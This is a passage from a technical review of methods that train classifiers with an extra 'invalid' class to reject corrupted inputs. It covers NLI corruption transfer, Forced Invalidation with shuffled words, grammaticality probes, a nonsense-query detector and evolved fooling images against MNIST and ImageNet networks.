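The results also don't include the nine models' accuracy on clean inputs or their rate of false rejections. A model that rejected every input would score 100% in every column. The CopySort model accepts nearly all PBSMT output, so it can't be rejecting much ordinary text, but the Drop model might be. Drop examples resemble ordinary text more than most corruptions do, so a model trained to reject them is likely to reject more ordinary sentences. If the Drop model wrongly rejected 10% of ordinary sentences, its average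 of 87.4% would be much less impressive.

The cut-off could also explain some of the low figures. If Gupta and colleagues again corrupted half of the training set, each model had 0.5 invalid examples for every clean one, compared with 4.5 when they used all nine corruptions. By the earlier formula, an input whose best task label has a probability of 0.9 would then need a $q/p$ above 1.80 to be rejected, instead of 0.20. The Sort model might well assign Drop examples a higher invalid probability than ordinary sentences, but one still too low to reject them. AUROC would show this, because it depends only on how a model ranks the inputs and not on the cut-off.

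The largest gap in the experiments is that no model was trained on eight corruptions and tested on the ninth. The 97.10% detection rate on MNLI comes from a model trained and tested on all nine, so it should be compared with the 99.0% on the diagonal. A model could score 97.10% by learning nine unrelated signatures, such as a repeated word for Repeat and a one-word hypothesis for CopyOne, or by recognising when a sentence has lost its meaning. Testing on the same nine corruptions can't distinguish these two models, which would behave very differently on a tenth.

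The transfer table allows a guess at the missing results. Eight of the nine possible runs would include Drop in training. If adding seven more types doesn't weaken what the model learns from Drop, detection of the held-out type should average about 87% or better across those eight runs. Some runs would be too easy to be informative, because a model trained on Reverse and Shuffle is known to catch Sort. Holding out a whole family of corruptions would be a harder test.

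The run without Drop is the hardest to predict. Models trained on one of the other corruptions detected only 25.9% of Drop examples on average. If different models detected different examples, a model trained on all eight corruptions could do considerably better, but it could also do little better than the best model trained on one. This is probably the most useful of the nine runs because text is likely to lose words in practice, for instance through a bad transmission or a faulty scan.

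## Forced Invalidation with shuffled word groups

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained BERT-base to reject inputs with the wrong word order. Their method adds an invalid class, as the recipe with nine corruptions does, but every invalid example is a permutation of an ordinary one. On MNLI, the model detected between 94.52% and 99.21% of the pairs with a permuted premise, depending on the type of permutation, and rejected 1.36% of the ordinary pairs. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often their model rejects ordinary pairs.

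On their poster, Al-Negheimish and colleagues motivate the method with a shuffled question: "red more, balls cubes Which do or we shiny have blue and?" The original question may have been whether there are more red balls or more shiny and blue cubes, but the same words could also form a question about red cubes and shiny and blue balls, which may have a different answer. A model that answers the shuffled version is guessing which question the writer meant. Al-Negheimish's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Towards numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension*, describes the aim as flagging samples that "cannot be reliably answered". This covers more inputs than the definition of Gupta and colleagues, which requires that no label apply.

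### Cutting a sentence into runs

An n-gram permutation cuts a sentence into runs of n words and shuffles the runs, leaving the words inside each run in order. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used runs of one, two and three words in equal parts and added one permuted example for each ordinary one. For "The men are experts when it comes to electronics", the results could be:

| Words per run | Number of runs | Possible result |
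|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | it electronics the comes experts to are men when |
| 2 | 5 | when it electronics the men comes to are experts |
| 3 | 3 | comes to electronics experts when it the men are |

Three runs have only six possible orders, including the original. One of the other five is "experts when it comes to electronics the men are", which sounds odd but means the same as the original. In the training data, it would still have the label "invalid".

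Longer runs leave more of the sentence intact, because a permutation can separate neighbouring words only where two runs meet. A sentence cut into $m$ runs has $m-1$ such places, and a random order keeps $(m-1)/m$ of them intact on average, by the same calculation as for shuffled words. The average number of separated neighbours is therefore

$$(m-1)-\frac{m-1}{m}=\frac{(m-1)^2}{m}$$

In the MNLI validation data, the median premise has 16 words and the median hypothesis nine. For sentences of those lengths, the formula gives:

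| Words per run | Separated neighbours in a premise (of 15) | Separated neighbours in a hypothesis (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 (94%) | 7.1 (89%) |
| 2 | 6.1 (41%) | 3.2 (40%) |
| 3 | 4.2 (28%) | 1.3 (17%) |

With runs of one word, nearly every pair of neighbours in the result is new. With runs of three, a premise has only about four bad joins, and some of these may happen to read well. (Leaving out the original order raises the average for the nine-word hypothesis from 1.3 to 1.6.)

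Language models' reliance on local structure may add to the difficulty. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models could still perform their tasks when only the local structure of a text was intact, and made little use of its overall structure. If BERT also relies mainly on short stretches of a sentence, shuffling three-word groups will leave most of what it uses intact.

Very short sentences don't have enough words for this procedure, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues removed examples containing a sentence of fewer than three words. This cut the MNLI validation set from 9,815 pairs to 9,289. Unless punctuation counts as a word, a sentence of exactly three words is also a problem, because it forms a single run and its three-word permutation would be the intact sentence labelled "invalid".

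### Detection and false rejections on MNLI

The model detected 99.21% of permuted premises when single words were shuffled and 94.52% when runs of three words were shuffled. On 9,289 pairs, it missed about 73 and 509 respectively, or about seven times as many with three-word runs. Some of these misses may be defensible, because shuffling three-word runs is more likely than shuffling single words to leave a sentence that people can understand.

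The model rejected 1.36% of ordinary pairs, or about 126. These false rejections can therefore account for at most 1.36 points of any loss in clean accuracy, and for less if the model would have mislabelled some of those pairs anyway.

On the poster, Al-Negheimish and colleagues claim that the method does not harm performance on ordinary inputs. Their comparison is better controlled than the earlier one in one respect. They trained the ordinary and Forced Invalidation models with the same settings, including five epochs for NLI, so both models made the same number of passes over the ordinary examples.

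The choice of data may partly explain the low false rejection rate. Removing very short sentences excludes premises such as "Clearly, yes.", which occurs in MNLI and might look like a fragment to a model that has learned to reject broken text. The one-to-one ratio should also help, because it makes an ideal classifier less likely to reject an input than the 4.5 to 1 mixture does.

Permuting premises, unlike corrupting only hypotheses, can make untidy wording in a premise weak evidence of corruption. MNLI's telephone transcripts contain premises such as "okay well i live in Carrollton", so the false rejections could be concentrated in that genre. A breakdown by genre would show whether they are.

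If one input in 100 had a premise shuffled in groups of three consecutive words, only about 41% of the inputs this model rejects would be corrupted.

### New sentences with familiar damage

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also tested MNLI-trained models on the three ANLI datasets, whose hypotheses people wrote specifically to mislead NLI models. Detection rates ranged from 93.89% to 100%, and false rejection rates from 0.50% to 1.33%. Each set has about 1,000 ordinary pairs, so the models wrongly rejected between five and 16 per set.

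The poster presents this as generalisation to "similar unseen tasks". It is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the normal word order of MNLI sentences. But the program that scrambled the ANLI sentences was the same one that had produced the training examples, so the type of corruption was not new. Putting these results beside the transfer experiment of Gupta and colleagues shows which combinations each study covers:

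| Source of the sentences | Corruption seen in training | Corruption not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94.52–99.21% detected (permuted MNLI premises) | 60.5% detected on average (Gupta and colleagues) |
| Different from training | 93.89–100% detected (ANLI) | Neither study tested this |

The percentages come from different models and corruptions, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar corruption is large, while changing the source of the sentences made hardly any difference. We would expect this if a model detects bad joins between words. A permuted ANLI sentence has the same kind of bad join as a permuted MNLI sentence, whatever its subject, but a sentence corrupted in another way may have none.

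Corrupted premises are not necessarily harder to spot in ANLI than in MNLI, even though ANLI is the harder inference task. ANLI premises are much longer, with a median of 52 to 54 words. Cutting a 54-word premise into runs of three gives 18 runs, and shuffling them separates about 16 pairs of neighbouring runs. Shuffling a 16-word premise separates only about four, so the model has about four times as many breaks to detect in the longer premise.

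Shuffling longer runs of words would be a harder test and would need no new data. Shuffling a 16-word premise in four-word runs separates only 2.25 pairs of neighbouring words on average. If detection fell steeply when runs grew from three words to four, the model would be relying on patterns specific to the permutations in its training data.

Deleted words would be an even better test. If training on Drop transferred so well because the damage is mild, Forced Invalidation might also do well on missing words, since shuffling three-word groups creates an even smaller share of new neighbours. But Al-Negheimish and colleagues evaluated their models only on ordinary text and the three kinds of permutation used in training.

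### An effect on word-overlap shortcuts

Forced Invalidation also changed how models handled some intact sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) created HANS, a test set for three shortcuts that often work on MNLI but are not valid rules of inference. Each example below tempts a model to answer "entailment" when the premise does not entail the hypothesis:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
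| Lexical overlap: all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

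HANS also contains entailed pairs, on which each shortcut gives the correct answer. A model that always follows the shortcuts would score 100% on these pairs and 0% on the non-entailed ones.

The ordinary MNLI model labelled only 0.58% of the non-entailed pairs correctly in the subsequence category and 2.66% in the constituent category. After Forced Invalidation, accuracy rose to 38.14% and 11.48%. Both scores are still below the 50% that random guessing between entailment and non-entailment would achieve, so the model still relied on the shortcuts, though less than before.

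Accuracy on entailed pairs fell in the lexical-overlap category. A model that stops treating overlap as proof of entailment will mislabel some pairs that it used to get right for a bad reason, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean the model understands less.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) saw the same trade-off in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, where they trained BERT on additional examples with the subject and object swapped. For example, they turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair as non-entailment. With 1,215 such examples, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs but fell on the entailed pairs. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84%.

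Min and colleagues also shuffled the words of the premise and the hypothesis in MNLI pairs, gave each pair a random label, and added at most 1,215 of these pairs to the training set. This did not improve results on HANS. They concluded that the added examples have to reflect real syntax. That is hard to reconcile with the gains from Forced Invalidation, whose added examples are also just permuted sentences.

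The methods differ in how many permuted examples they use and how they label them, and either difference could explain the contrast. Forced Invalidation adds as many permuted examples as there are ordinary ones, which for MNLI means hundreds of thousands. It also gives them all the same label, so a model can lower its loss by learning to recognise them, whereas with random labels it can learn at most to be unsure about them. Training with 1,215 shuffled pairs labelled "invalid" would show which difference matters.

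It is less clear why recognising permutations should help with intact sentences. Nothing in the invalid examples shows that "The doctor near the actor danced" fails to entail "The actor danced". Perhaps the training makes BERT include more information about word order in the vector passed to the output layer, which also improves its NLI predictions. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that the causal mechanism is not obvious and that they don't know whether the model's position encodings play a part.

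The gain on HANS could also come from how answers are scored. HANS has two labels, so researchers usually count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. If the scoring counts "invalid" as non-entailment too, rejecting HANS pairs would raise accuracy on non-entailed pairs without any better reasoning. HANS sentences come from templates, and the model might reject awkward ones such as "The tourists by the actor called the authors". However, rejections would have to be far more common than the rates of about 1% on MNLI and ANLI to explain a gain of 38 points. They should also lower accuracy on entailed pairs by a similar amount, since the premises look alike. Counting the "invalid" answers on HANS would show whether rejections explain the gain.

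Accuracy can also change by chance, especially on lexical overlap. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. Forced Invalidation changes both the output layer and the sequence of training examples, so accuracy on these pairs could shift substantially by chance alone. A change is therefore weak evidence that the method had an effect unless it recurs over several runs.

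The jump from 0.58% to 38.14% in the subsequence category is more reliable. It is hard to attribute to chance because McCoy and colleagues found reasonably consistent performance in the other five categories of HANS. The gain of about nine points in the constituent category is more doubtful.

### Arithmetic, grammar and multiple choice

Forced Invalidation was first developed for reading-comprehension models, which often gave the same answer to a shuffled question as to the original. The main dataset was DROP, which requires models to combine facts from a passage, often by counting or arithmetic. In the part that Al-Negheimish and colleagues used, the median question has 11 words and the median passage has 182. They report that the method made models more sensitive to word order in questions and preserved performance on ordinary questions. The models included versions built on BERT-base and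 BERT-large.

CoLA is an odd case because its task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. A shuffled sentence usually still has a correct label, "unacceptable", so shuffling is not a destructive transformation in the sense of Gupta and colleagues. The ordinary model nevertheless classified many shuffled sentences as acceptable. After Forced Invalidation, the model classified them as invalid, which is an improvement, although "unacceptable" would have been correct without an extra label.

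Some of CoLA's "unacceptable" sentences may also have the wrong word order, which can make them look much like the permuted sentences labelled "invalid". The median CoLA sentence has only seven words, so a permutation that keeps runs of three words together leaves only one or two places where adjacent words don't fit. These conditions make false rejections more of a risk than on MNLI.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested one other language, Arabic, by training the encoder ArBERT on Arabic NLI data. The ordinary model again responded little to permuted words, and the retrained model learned to flag them. It remains unclear how well the method works in languages with freer word order than English, where a permutation is more likely to produce a valid sentence.

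The method was least successful on SWAG, in which a model reads a sentence and picks the most plausible of four endings. A typical multiple-choice model scores the endings and chooses the one with the highest score, so it has no natural place for an invalid label. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore changed only the training data, expecting accuracy on shuffled input to fall to the level of guessing. Accuracy fell that far when they shuffled the text within the endings, but shuffling the first sentence had little effect.

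They trace the failure to the dataset. A model trained on SWAG can choose the right ending for 60% of the examples without seeing the first sentence, compared with 25% for guessing, so it has little need to use that sentence or its word order. This explanation is convincing for the ordinary model but less so for the retrained one, because examples with permuted first sentences, if the training data included them, should have made the first sentence useful to the model.

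Even where the SWAG results were as intended, the model doesn't reject corrupted inputs. It guesses one of the four endings, and a user can't tell that guess from an answer based on the input.

The method seems to have had little independent testing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in one sentence of their literature review in *Word Order's Impacts*, but they test ChatGPT on scrambled text without this training.

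### Rejection training before the task

Teaching BERT about word order once and reusing the encoder would take less effort than adding permuted examples to every new dataset. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tried this by training BERT to separate ordinary Wikipedia sentences from permuted ones, then using the resulting encoder in place of the standard one in a DROP model. After training on DROP, the model still gave the same predictions for permuted examples as for ordinary ones.

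A similar two-stage procedure in *Out of Order* did make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order on RTE. The experiments differ in model, corruption and task, and any of these could explain the different outcomes. RTE is also much smaller than DROP, so fine-tuning on it may erase less of what the encoder learned beforehand.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues take the failure as a sign that a model benefits from an explicit way to flag invalid inputs. That is plausible, since the DROP model in this experiment had no way to report a permuted question even if it recognised one. However, the experiment removed both the invalid label and the permuted examples during training on DROP. To separate their effects, one could keep the invalid output after the preliminary training but fine-tune only on ordinary DROP questions. If the model then stopped flagging permuted questions, the missing label could not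 fully explain the failure, and developers would have to include corrupted examples in the training data for each task.

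## Whether encoders carry a general signal of error

An invalid class would transfer more easily to new corruptions if the encoder's vectors for all kinds of damaged sentences already shared a feature, because fine-tuning would only have to connect that feature to the new output. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, looked for such a feature by training classifiers on one kind of error and testing them on others. With vectors from older recurrent encoders, the classifiers did little better than guessing on unfamiliar errors. With vectors from BERT, the best classifier for each unfamiliar error was right 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it was still less accurate than a classifier trained on that error.

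### Four errors that keep the words

The sentences were premises from MNLI, and each dataset contained one type of error. Wu and Ettinger illustrate the four types with the sentence "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike":

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Modifier and noun swapped | A man wearing a scarf yellow rides a bike. |
| Verb and object swapped | A man wearing a yellow scarf a bike rides. |
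| Subject and object nouns swapped | A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man. |
| Verb agreement broken | A man wearing a yellow scarf ride a bike. |

The three swaps keep the same words, and the fourth change affects only a verb ending, so word choice is almost no help in telling corrupted sentences from intact ones. A classifier given only the average of the word vectors, which discards word order, scored 50% on the swaps and 56.5% on agreement. Each dataset had 71,000 training sentences and 8,900 test sentences, half of them intact. Both versions of a sentence were always in the same split, so no classifier was trained on either version of a test sentence.

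Wu and Ettinger did not fine-tune the encoders. For BERT and RoBERTa, they averaged a sentence's final token vectors and passed the result to a small network with one hidden layer. A linear classifier did nearly as well on the swaps. With BERT's vectors, for instance, it detected swapped verbs and objects with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the small network. The output layer of an NLI model is also linear, so an invalid class could in principle use the same information.

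### Accuracy on unfamiliar errors

The table compares BERT with GenSen, the strongest of the three recurrent encoders on most of the errors. "Best transfer" is the highest accuracy among the three classifiers that were each trained on a single other error. The last column gives the accuracy of one classifier trained on all three other errors together.

| Error in the test | GenSen, same error (%) | GenSen, best transfer (%) | BERT, same error (%) | BERT, best transfer (%) | BERT, other three together (%) |
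|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier and noun | 80.1 | 57.3 | 83.5 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| Verb and object | 87.8 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
| Subject and object | 62.3 | 53.2 | 81.2 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 74.7 | 53.3 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 71.3 |

GenSen's vectors contain information about each error, but little of it is shared between errors. When the training and test errors matched, RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on all four errors, scoring between 85.9% and 95.3%. Its transfer results were also above chance and below its matched results, though Wu and Ettinger give them only in a chart.

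Transfer between the three swaps is weaker evidence for a general signal than it looks, because all three put words in unusual places. Wu and Ettinger make a similar point about an older dataset of swapped neighbouring words. Training on that dataset often transferred best to Wu and Ettinger's own swaps, which would be expected even without a general signal. The agreement error is a better test because it leaves the word order intact. BERT's best transfer to it was 70.3%, which keeps a little over half of the matched classifier's advantage over guessing, compared with 72% to 79% for the swaps.

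Swapped verbs and objects were the easiest error to detect, but training on them often transferred less well than training on swapped modifiers and nouns. Similarly, in the nine-by-nine table of Gupta and colleagues, Drop was the hardest corruption to detect and the most useful for training.

The last column of the table shows results from an experiment that Gupta and colleagues did not run, in which one type of error is held out and all the others are used in training. For BERT, the results differed from those of the best single training error by −0.9 to +0.9 points, so training on a variety of errors did not improve transfer. However, the comparison disadvantages joint training, because Wu and Ettinger kept the total amount of training data the same, which left fewer examples of each error, and because the best single error is known only after the test. Matching that result would still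 be useful to a developer who can't predict the next error.

A second test combined three error datasets from an earlier study, and BERT's accuracy on the four errors was 0.8 to 5.1 points below the best result from training on a single dataset. Training on CoLA, the grammatical-acceptability dataset, usually transferred about as well as training on one of those three datasets, although CoLA is much smaller. Its errors are more varied, which may have helped. If so, combining a few kinds of artificial error is less useful for training than using varied natural errors.

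### Ordinary sentences that look wrong

Wu and Ettinger also ran the trained classifiers on 10,000 unaltered sentences from another dataset. The three swap classifiers flagged between 2.6% and 4.9% of them with BERT's vectors and between 3.6% and 7.8% with RoBERTa's. The agreement classifiers flagged 32.0% and 22.1%, respectively, mostly because of past-tense verbs. These verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so they were rare in the agreement training data and gave no information about agreement when they did appear.

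The three swap classifiers flagged the same sentences far more often than chance would predict. Of the sentences that at least one classifier flagged, all three flagged 7.3% with BERT and 9.6% with RoBERTa. Given the classifiers' individual rates, these shares amount to about 66 sentences with BERT and 127 with RoBERTa. If the classifiers had made their mistakes independently, we would expect about one and two. Something about these sentences evidently leads a classifier to flag them, whichever swap it was trained on.

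Many of these sentences have an odd structure, such as "Three rusty screws down and Beth spoke, making him jump," and others are fragments. Wu and Ettinger take this as a sign that the classifiers had learned a legitimate notion of oddity. But an NLI model should accept most such sentences, since a reader can understand them on a second reading.

Other false alarms were specific to one classifier. The one trained on swapped modifiers and nouns flagged a sentence containing "a lovely misty gray", where an adjective comes last, and the one trained on swapped verbs and objects flagged "Slowly, the gatehouse rose", which ends in a verb. These errors seem to come from simple position cues. To test how much such cues could explain, Wu and Ettinger removed function words such as articles and prepositions and repeated the matched experiments. BERT and RoBERTa lost a substantial part of their accuracy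 on the swaps, but the remaining accuracy showed that rough positions of nouns and verbs account for some of the detection.

*How is BERT surprised?* gives another reason to doubt that there is only one signal. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) modelled the normal range of vectors at each layer and looked for sentences that fell outside it. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning, and violations of common sense did not stand out at any intermediate layer. They conclude that separate mechanisms detect different anomalies. Those mechanisms could still feed into a shared feature at the final layer, which Wu and Ettinger tested.

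### Slight errors and destroyed sentences

None of the four errors is destructive in the sense of Gupta and colleagues. "A man wearing a yellow scarf ride a bike" still entails that a man is on a bike. The sentence in which a bike rides a man also has a clear meaning, though an absurd one. A model that assigned the invalid class to every error would therefore reject text by careless typists and language learners that still has a valid label. A general error signal is useful for rejection only if it is much stronger for a destroyed sentence than for a slightly faulty one, so that a cut-off can separate them.

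In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied six text-generating models with one to nine billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal vectors as input, to separate ordinary sentences from crudely damaged copies. They made these copies by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling a stretch of five. They then tested the probes on subtler errors that linguists had collected or constructed. On CoLA, the AUROC was between about 0.75 and 0.82.

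Transfer in the other direction was nearly perfect. Probes trained on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, separated the crudely damaged sentences from the originals with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. Crude damage is easier to detect, but the result is still striking for deleted words, which accounted for about a third of the damaged sentences. Even if a probe detected the other two thirds perfectly, an overall AUROC of 0.97 would require at least 0.91 on deletions.

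By contrast, models that Gupta and colleagues trained on one of the other corruptions caught only 25.9% of Drop examples on average. The difference may come from the much larger models, the wide range of errors in BLiMP, or the measure, since AUROC, unlike a detection rate, doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 text-generating models. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences ($\mu_1$) and of ungrammatical ones ($\mu_0$), and took the difference

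$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

as the direction of grammaticality. After centring the vectors, the probe calls a sentence $x$ grammatical if $\theta^{\top}x > 0$. Li and Kim fitted such a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested it on all 40. With vectors from the end of the sentence, 94.4% of the combinations succeeded for Llama-3.1-8B but only 7.8% for the smallest model, Pythia-14m.

A probe counted as successful if it beat one trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five points, so an accuracy of about 55% could be enough. Five of the strongest models averaged 66.6% accuracy in English. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher on average when the training and test errors belonged to the same area of grammar. As with BERT, part of the signal is general and part is specific to the error. A filter with an accuracy near 67% would reject far too many ordinary sentences.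 However, Li and Kim deliberately chose a weak probe, so a stronger classifier might extract more.

### Is the signal just low probability?

Wu and Ettinger suggest that their classifiers may detect improbable sentences rather than faulty ones. This matters for an invalid class because a detector of improbable text would reject unusual but valid sentences. Li and Kim tested the idea by training probes on grammatical sentences chosen to be improbable and ungrammatical sentences chosen to be probable. If the probes relied on probability, accuracy should have dropped to about chance, but the largest average drop for any model was 3.2 points.

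Wang and colleagues found only weak to moderate rank correlations, from 0.09 to 0.47, between their probes' scores and sentence probability. Their probes were also worse than probability at telling plausible sentences ("The actor won the award") from implausible ones ("The actor won the battle"). This is an advantage for rejection because an implausible hypothesis still has an NLI label. Sentence probability is therefore unlikely to explain the probes' results in text-generating models, but none of these studies repeated the test on BERT or RoBERTa.

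### A nonsense detector on a fine-tuned model

A signal in an encoder's vectors may not affect its answers. Li and Kim make this point about language models, whose vectors can contain grammatical information that doesn't affect the output probabilities. Fine-tuning could also weaken the signal, because ordinary NLI training doesn't reward preserving it.

A detector built by Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, suggests that much of it survives. They wanted to recognise nonsense queries from people trying to copy a model. They took BERT-large after fine-tuning on MNLI and trained a separate classifier on its final-layer vectors and its three logits. The real examples were MNLI pairs. For the nonsense premises, they took Wikipedia sentences and replaced the rarer words with random common ones, and they made each hypothesis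 by replacing three words of the premise. They tested the detector on new pairs of this kind and on two other kinds of nonsense:

| Nonsense in the test | Accuracy with vectors and logits (%) | Accuracy with logits only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Wikipedia sentences, as in training | 99.3 | 90.7 |
| Random common words | 99.1 | 91.2 |
| Real MNLI pairs with shuffled words | 87.4 | 82.3 |

These figures cover real and nonsense pairs together, so they aren't detection rates. In the first test, half the pairs were real, so an accuracy of 99.3% means the detector rejected at most 1.4% of real pairs. If the shuffled test was also half real, the detector must have rejected about 75% of the shuffled pairs.

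The 99.1% on random words is less informative than the shuffled result. In the random pairs, the hypothesis also differed from the premise in up to three words, so the detector could have relied on that pattern. Shuffled MNLI pairs have neither this pattern nor the vocabulary of Wikipedia. The detector missed a quarter of them, but catching the rest is good evidence of a shared signal.

The same fine-tuned model had labelled one pair of random word strings a contradiction with a probability of 99.89%, although its vectors contained enough information to separate nonsense from real text. Even the three logits contained a good deal of this information, possibly because their overall level, which softmax discards, differs between real and nonsense pairs.

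Krishna and colleagues also tried an extra label in place of a separate detector. They trained BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset in which about a third of the questions have no answer in the passage. The model had seen no nonsense in training, but it marked 97.2% of the queries made of random words as unanswerable. When the passage was real and only the question was scrambled, the rate was 78.6%. The model may not need a signal of error to reject these queries, because "no answer" is a reasonable response to a question that makes no sense.

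## An extra class against optimised images and real out-of-scope questions

The corruptions in the NLI experiments follow rules that researchers fixed before training, and nearly all of them leave visibly broken text. Two experiments outside NLI each change one of these conditions. In the first, a program searches for meaningless images that the retrained classifier still accepts. In the second, the inputs to reject are fluent questions about things a dialogue system can't do. The extra class did worse in both than you would expect from its 97% detection rate on MNLI. In the image experiment, it gave almost no protection on handwritten digits but helped a good deal on photographs. In the dialogue experiment, it caught between 40% and 59% of the questions when used with BERT.

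### Evolving images against a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) produced their images with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, the algorithm keeps the image that the classifier gives the highest probability. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random, and substitutes the new image in every class where it scores higher than the one kept. In the retraining experiments, a small network drew each image by computing each pixel's brightness or colour from its position, which favours regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

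They attacked two classifiers, one trained on MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and one on ImageNet (1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes). After 200 generations, the median confidence on the evolved MNIST images was 99.99%, although they looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the median was 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the 86.7% for real photos that the network classified correctly.

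The obvious remedy is to put the fooling images in a new class and retrain. Nguyen and colleagues did this on MNIST, then evolved new images against the retrained network and added those to the same class, repeating the process until they had 15 networks. The extra class started with 6,000 images, as many as an average digit class, and gained 1,000 with each later network. By the end it held 19,000 of the 79,000 training images, or 24%.

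| Network | Images in the extra class | Error on digits (%) | Old fooling images recognised (%) | Median confidence on new fooling images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | – | 99.99 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.87 | 97.5 | 97.42 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.83 | 98.6 | 72.52 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.98 | 99.9 | 76.13 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 1.01 | 99.7 | 99.96 |
| 15 | 19,000 | 0.95 | 99.9 | 99.15 |

The recognition rates can be calculated from two error rates in the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, one for the digits alone and one for the digits together with held-out fooling images from earlier rounds. The 15th network made 97 errors on the 12,300 validation images. Of these, 95 were on the 10,000 digits, so the other two were on the 2,300 held-out fooling images.

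The network therefore learned to assign the kind of images it was trained to reject to the extra class, with no clear loss of accuracy on digits. A test with images from the same source as the training data would have shown a detection rate of 99.9%. But the next search still found images that the network classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.15%. This confidence dropped noticeably for networks 4 and 7 but returned to above 97% for the network after each, so the extra rounds brought no lasting progress.

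*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, calls an extra class "an upper bound of sorts" on achievable performance when the unwanted inputs are known in advance. The MNIST result shows how far below that bound a network can fall when someone searches for inputs it fails to reject. The 97% on MNLI is the same kind of bound, because the model had seen the transformations in training and none of them involves searching for sentences that it fails to label invalid.

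### One round on ImageNet

On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photos stayed at 42.6%. Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 fooling images in the extra class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class. They report that without this imbalance, retraining didn't prevent fooling.

A median confidence of 11.7% is low even compared with the original network's median of 33.7% on photos it misclassified, so a modest confidence threshold would stop the typical evolved image. But someone trying to get an image past the classifier needs only one success, and we can infer little about the highest-scoring images from the median. There was also no second round, possibly because training the network took about ten days on one graphics processor.

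### Why ImageNet and MNIST differ

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can more easily tell the evolved images from photographs than from digits. As evidence, they showed the retrained ImageNet network 70 images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. These pictures come from the same kind of drawing network as the evolved images, but people had selected them and they were recognisable. The classifier put 45 of the 70 in the extra class. It had evidently learned features of the generator, not just of the particular images it was trained on.

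The explanation is plausible but needs refinement, because the MNIST networks also separated old fooling images from digits almost perfectly. The same subtraction for ImageNet gives a recognition rate of at least 96%, so the datasets hardly differ in this respect. They must differ in how much of the generator's possible output the learned features cover. On ImageNet, smooth, repeated patterns may be enough to distinguish nearly all of the generator's possible images from photographs. Digits are simple shapes themselves, so the generator may have many ways to produce images without the features that identified its earlier ones.

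If so, the network succeeded on ImageNet by learning to recognise one generator, as the NLI model seemed to do when it rejected readable PBSMT output. Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by mutating pixels directly and by following the classifier's gradient, but they report no test of the retrained network on either kind. The unchanged error rate covers only ordinary photos, so the network could have become worse at unusual but valid pictures, as the Picbreeder result suggests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a related method, training for uncertainty on outliers, lowered accuracy on familiar classes by over 10% under changed conditions.

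Other differences between the datasets explain less:

- **Number of classes and images.** Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger datasets and more classes make a network harder to fool, but they offer this to explain why evolution did badly on ImageNet's many cat and dog classes. The original ImageNet network had the same photos and all but one of the same classes, and its median was still 88.1%.
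- **Share of fooling images.** By the earlier formula for an ideal classifier, an image whose best label has a probability of 0.9 belongs in the extra class only if the generator is at least 130 times as likely as the source of photos to produce it. For the last MNIST network, the limit is 2.8. The MNIST mixture favoured rejection far more, so the share can't explain why MNIST did worse, although it mattered within ImageNet.
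- **Search effort.** Evolution was slower on ImageNet from the start. The retrained network may have plenty of gaps that 5,000 generations of random changes didn't reach.

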